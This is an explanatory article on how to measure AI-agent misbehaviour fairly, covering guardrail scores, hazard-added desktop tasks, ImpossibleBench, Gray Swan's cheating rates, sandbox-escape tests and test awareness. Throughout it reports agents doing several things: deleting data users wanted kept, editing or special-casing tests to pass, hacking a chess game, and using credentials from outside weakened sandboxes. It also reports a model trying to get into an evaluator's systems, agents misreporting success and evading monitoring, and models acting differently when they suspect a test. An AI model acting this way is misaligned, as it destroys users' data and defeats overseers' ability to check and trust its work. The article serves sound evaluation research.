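Even when every guardrail is tested on the same cases, the scores depend on what share of those cases are unsafe. A guardrail called DeAction caught only 21% of the unsafe actions but scored almost perfectly on 49 actions from ordinary runs. All 49 were acceptable, so approving everything would have scored 100%. On 58 actions from tasks with added hazards, approving everything would have scored 53%, and only one of the four guardrails did better.

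### Adding a hazard to a task the agent can do

The other half of *OSGuard* tests agents on whole tasks. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan took 40 desktop tasks that their agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5, could already complete, and made 45 hazardous versions of them. Each version keeps the user's instruction and a safe way to finish, but changes the files or settings. In one task, the user asks the agent to clear their YouTube history. The altered browser also contains history from other sites, so an agent that deletes all the history finishes the task but destroys records the user wanted to keep.

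Software checks whether the agent completed the original task and whether it preserved what it should have, for example by comparing files before and after. The agent finished 28 of 45 tasks safely (62.2%) and the other 17 unsafely. It did worst where the danger was overwriting or deleting something.

The agent finished every task, so none of its safe results came from getting stuck. Counting violations per episode would be adequate here, since every run contained the hazard and the agent got far enough to face it. However, the sample is small, with a Wilson interval of 25% to 52% for the unsafe share, and the test covers only one agent.

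If evaluators extend the design to other agents, some of those agents may be unable to do all 40 tasks even without the hazard, and their failures would again look like safety. Evaluators could keep only the tasks that every agent can do, but the weakest agent would then determine which tasks remain, and most of those would probably be easy.

Adding the best guardrail made little difference. It turned one unsafe run into a safe one, stopped another unsafe run, and stopped one run that had been safe. Unsafe completions fell from 17 to 15, and safe completions stayed at 28.

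### Tasks with no honest solution

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, took the opposite approach and removed the safe way to succeed. They started with coding tasks that had a written specification and automatic tests, then changed the tests to contradict the specification. For example, the specification may ask for a function that recognizes prime numbers, while a test requires it to answer that 7 is not prime. An agent can pass that test only by breaking the specification, for instance by adding a special case for 7 or by editing the test.

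The researchers told agents to follow the specification, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. The cheating rate is the share of impossible tasks that the agent passes, so an honest agent scores zero.

ImpossibleBench made two versions of 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a set of real software repairs. One version changed one expected answer in the tests, and GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the tasks. The other added a test that contradicted an existing one, and GPT-5 cheated on 54%. On a separate set of 103 self-contained programming problems, each with one expected answer changed, it cheated on 2.9%.

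Instructions also had a large effect. On the programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of tasks under a loose prompt and 1% under the strictest one. The strict prompt reduced o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. Giving agents an explicit way to hand the task back to a person also reduced cheating. On the software repairs with contradictory tests, it cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. A cheating rate therefore depends on the task and the instructions as well as the model.

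The design gives every agent the same reason to cheat, but not the same ability. Zhong and colleagues count only successful cheating, so an agent that tries to rig the tests and fails gets the same score as an honest one. Some of their results suggest that this matters:

- More capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7.
- Models cheated more on the impossible versions of easier tasks. The researchers suggest that an agent may need to understand the code before it can find a shortcut.
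- Claude models cheated mainly by editing the tests. When the researchers restored the original tests before scoring, that method stopped working, which lowered Claude Opus 4.1's score whether or not it was any less willing.

An attempt rate would help here, but someone would have to recognize the failed attempts, and even successful ones are hard to spot. Claude models acting as monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on the programming problems and 42% to 65% on the software repairs. A pass shows that the agent broke the specification, but the agent may not have meant to. Some agents justified their code as keeping compatibility with older versions, and it was unclear whether they had misunderstood the task.

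### When ability reduces temptation

So far, the main worry has been that a weak agent looks safe because it cannot do harm. Cheating can have the opposite bias. An agent that can solve a task honestly has little reason to cheat, so a capable agent may have a low cheating rate simply because it seldom gets stuck. If an agent cheats only when it is stuck,

cheating rate = share of tasks where it gets stuck × share of those where it cheats

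Suppose neither agent below ever cheats on a task it can solve, and both know how to cheat.

| | Stronger agent | Weaker agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it can solve honestly | 90% | 40% |
| Cheats when stuck | 50% | 20% |
| Cheating rate on ordinary tasks | 5% | 12% |
| Cheating rate on impossible tasks | 50% | 20% |

The stronger agent cheats less than half as often as the weaker one on ordinary tasks, but two and a half times as often on impossible tasks, where both are always stuck. The ordinary rate better predicts how much cheating an employer will see this month, while the impossible-task rate better predicts what will happen when the employer assigns harder work.

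Some evidence suggests that frustration increases cheating. Zhong and colleagues found that letting agents resubmit after failing the tests raised the average cheating rate on contradictory software repairs from 33% to 38%. But resubmitting also gives an agent more chances to get a trick to work.

In another test with no realistic way to win honestly, Palisade Research, which studies risky AI behavior, told models to beat Stockfish, a chess engine far too strong for them. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that o3 never won fairly and hacked the game in 88% of runs, while the older o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. Differences in honest chess ability can't explain that gap, because neither model had a chance of winning fairly.

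When tasks vary in difficulty, the two biases may partly cancel. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set limits. Every model sometimes tried to go outside the limits, and attempts did not clearly rise or fall with capability. AISI takes this to mean that training methods matter as well as ability. That is plausible, but a flat trend could also occur if stronger models were better at spotting shortcuts and needed them less often. In the most extreme case, on a task that the evaluators had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's evaluation systems.

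Evaluators could separate the two effects by running each task in three versions: with a shortcut, without it, and with the shortcut as the only way to succeed. The version without the shortcut shows how often the agent can complete the task honestly. For the first version, evaluators could use the method in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026), which plants a shortcut in command-line tasks and uses software to detect whether the agent took it.

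### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the public *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test scores each of 20 models by the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. This is direct standardization with a weight of 1/25 for each scenario. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios take place in 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was using.

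| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Every model faced the same scenarios, so easier assignments do not explain these differences. But models can differ in their exposure to a hazard even within the same scenario. One model may never find the shortcut, and another may finish the task so easily that the shortcut offers no advantage.

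If models cheated only when stuck, and all were equally willing to cheat then, Gemini 3.8 Flash would have to get stuck in at least 62.8% of runs, and about 79 times as often as GPT-6.2 Astra. That is hard to believe for ordinary tasks, so much of the gap between them is probably a real difference in conduct. Unequal exposure could more easily explain the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, because Neon would only have to get stuck twice as often. Chance could also account for a gap of that size, since the interval for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same score as Fable 5.2, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

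Results for the same tasks without a shortcut would tell us more than extra repeats would. If Astra finishes nearly all of them, its 0.8% mostly reflects how it behaves when it doesn't need to cheat.

### Sandboxes with a way out

Anthropic's recent tests have a similar structure. Developers often run an agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the files and networks the agent can reach. In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) gave Claude models routine tasks in deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something outside that would help with the task. They recorded separately whether the agent reached outside and whether it then did something misaligned.

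Recent Claude models reached outside the sandbox in a fifth to a third of cases, but went on to misbehave far less often than earlier models. A single escape rate would not distinguish an agent that only looks outside from one that uses a password it finds there. Measures such as describing the sandbox's rules to the agent reduced reaching outside by up to 96%, so in some cases agents may have reached outside because they didn't know where the boundary was.

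Anthropic also reported that its Claude Mythos 5.2 model was less prone to escape its sandbox (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Mythos 5 (Help Net Security, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

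Inability probably doesn't explain the fall from 39% to 3.1%. O'Rahilly and Kaviani expect models to get better at finding ways out as they become more capable, and Mythos 5.2 is better than its predecessors at finding security flaws. Mythos 5.2 may have had less reason to look for a way out, if it can more often finish tasks without outside help. That could explain the whole fall only if it got stuck about one-thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, which evaluators could check by giving both models the same tasks in a sealed sandbox. Better conduct is the most natural explanation for most of the change, but the model may also have realized that it was being tested.

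### States an agent would never reach

One objection to creating exposure is that it may test a weak agent in situations it would never get into. Delivery robot A breaks the rule on half of its doorway visits but rarely gets there. If an evaluator starts it at the doorway 100 times, it will commit about 50 violations, compared with 5 in its own 100 episodes.

To estimate current harm, the evaluator can multiply the harm rate from the test by how often the agent meets the hazard in real use. Principal stratification avoids artificial starts but may leave few cases to compare.

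A harder problem is that the starting state includes the results of another agent's decisions. A careful agent might back up a folder at step 1, so that deleting a file at step 5 does no lasting damage. If the evaluator starts it at step 5 of a reference run with no backup, the loss counts against the agent even though it had no chance to make one. Similarly, a robot that always approaches the doorway slowly will do worse if the test starts it at a faster robot's speed.

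Starting agents earlier in the task gives them time to take their own precautions, but some will then avoid the hazard or fail to reach it, so exposure will differ again. Evaluators can use two starting points, one just before the hazard and one at the beginning of the task. They can also take starting states from several agents' runs, so that no single agent's habits shape the whole test.

### Who chooses the weights

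Weights don't affect the ranking when one agent is better at every type of hazard, as B was. But suppose a third agent, C, breaks the rule at 2% of easy hazards and 40% of hard ones, against B's 5% and 30%. If hard hazards have a weight of 10%, C's weighted violation rate is 5.8% and B's is 7.5%. With equal weights, C's is 21% and B's is 17.5%. C ranks as safer when the weight on hard hazards is below about 23%, and B ranks as safer above that.

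The right weights depend on what the score is for. A company choosing an agent should use the mix of hazards it expects in its own work, and give more weight to those that would do more damage. Weighting every scenario equally is simple, but it lets the benchmark's designers set each hazard type's weight by choosing how many scenarios of that type to write. Publishing the rate for each type lets readers apply their own weights. Faisal reports that Gray Swan releases its data by model and environment, which makes this possible. Fixing the weights for the headline score before testing stops developers from picking the most flattering ones.

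Constructed tests also overrepresent hazards on purpose, so their rates don't predict everyday behavior. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success and severe evasion of monitoring, each in about 2% of sessions. Those rates are far below GPT-5's 76% on one version of the impossible software repairs, but the results are compatible because every task in that benchmark is impossible, while most real tasks presumably are not. The models and the kinds of misconduct also differ.

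### Agents that recognize the test

Agents given the same hazard may still differ in whether they believe it is real. An unlocked sandbox with a useful password just outside may look like a trap. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure does not measure how often the model was sure of this or acted differently because of it.

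Anthropic's own audits come closer to measuring the effect. They use readings of the model's internal activity to judge whether awareness of a test shaped a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this happened in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The post objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test may behave better because it expects to be watched, or worse because it assumes nothing real is at stake.

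A simple bound shows why the size of the effect matters. Suppose an agent recognizes a share q of tests and never breaks a rule in those. Its violation rate in the rest is then

rate when unaware = observed rate ÷ (1 − q)

With an observed rate of 3.1%, the rate when the agent is unaware of being tested would be 5.4% if q is 43%, and 78% if q is 96%. Neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2, because the figures come from different tests and it is extreme to assume that the agent behaves perfectly whenever it recognizes a test. The results show that a low score means little if the agent recognizes nearly every test and behaves differently when it does.

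Recognizing tests can also distort comparisons between models. If two agents would behave identically in real use, the one better at spotting tests, likely the more capable one, could look safer. Hospitals have a similar problem when staff clean their hands more often in front of an observer, but it is milder because the observer can hide.

Evaluators can make the hazard less conspicuous. *OSGuard*'s small changes to ordinary desktop tasks are probably harder to recognize as tests than a sandbox with an obvious hole, though its published results do not test this. Evaluators can also run the same scenario with more and fewer signs of a test and compare the violation rates. If the rates match, recognition matters less, provided that the changes altered what the agent believed. Records of real use, like the coding sessions Zhang studied, largely avoid the problem of agents recognizing tests,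 but each agent in them again has its own mix of hazards.
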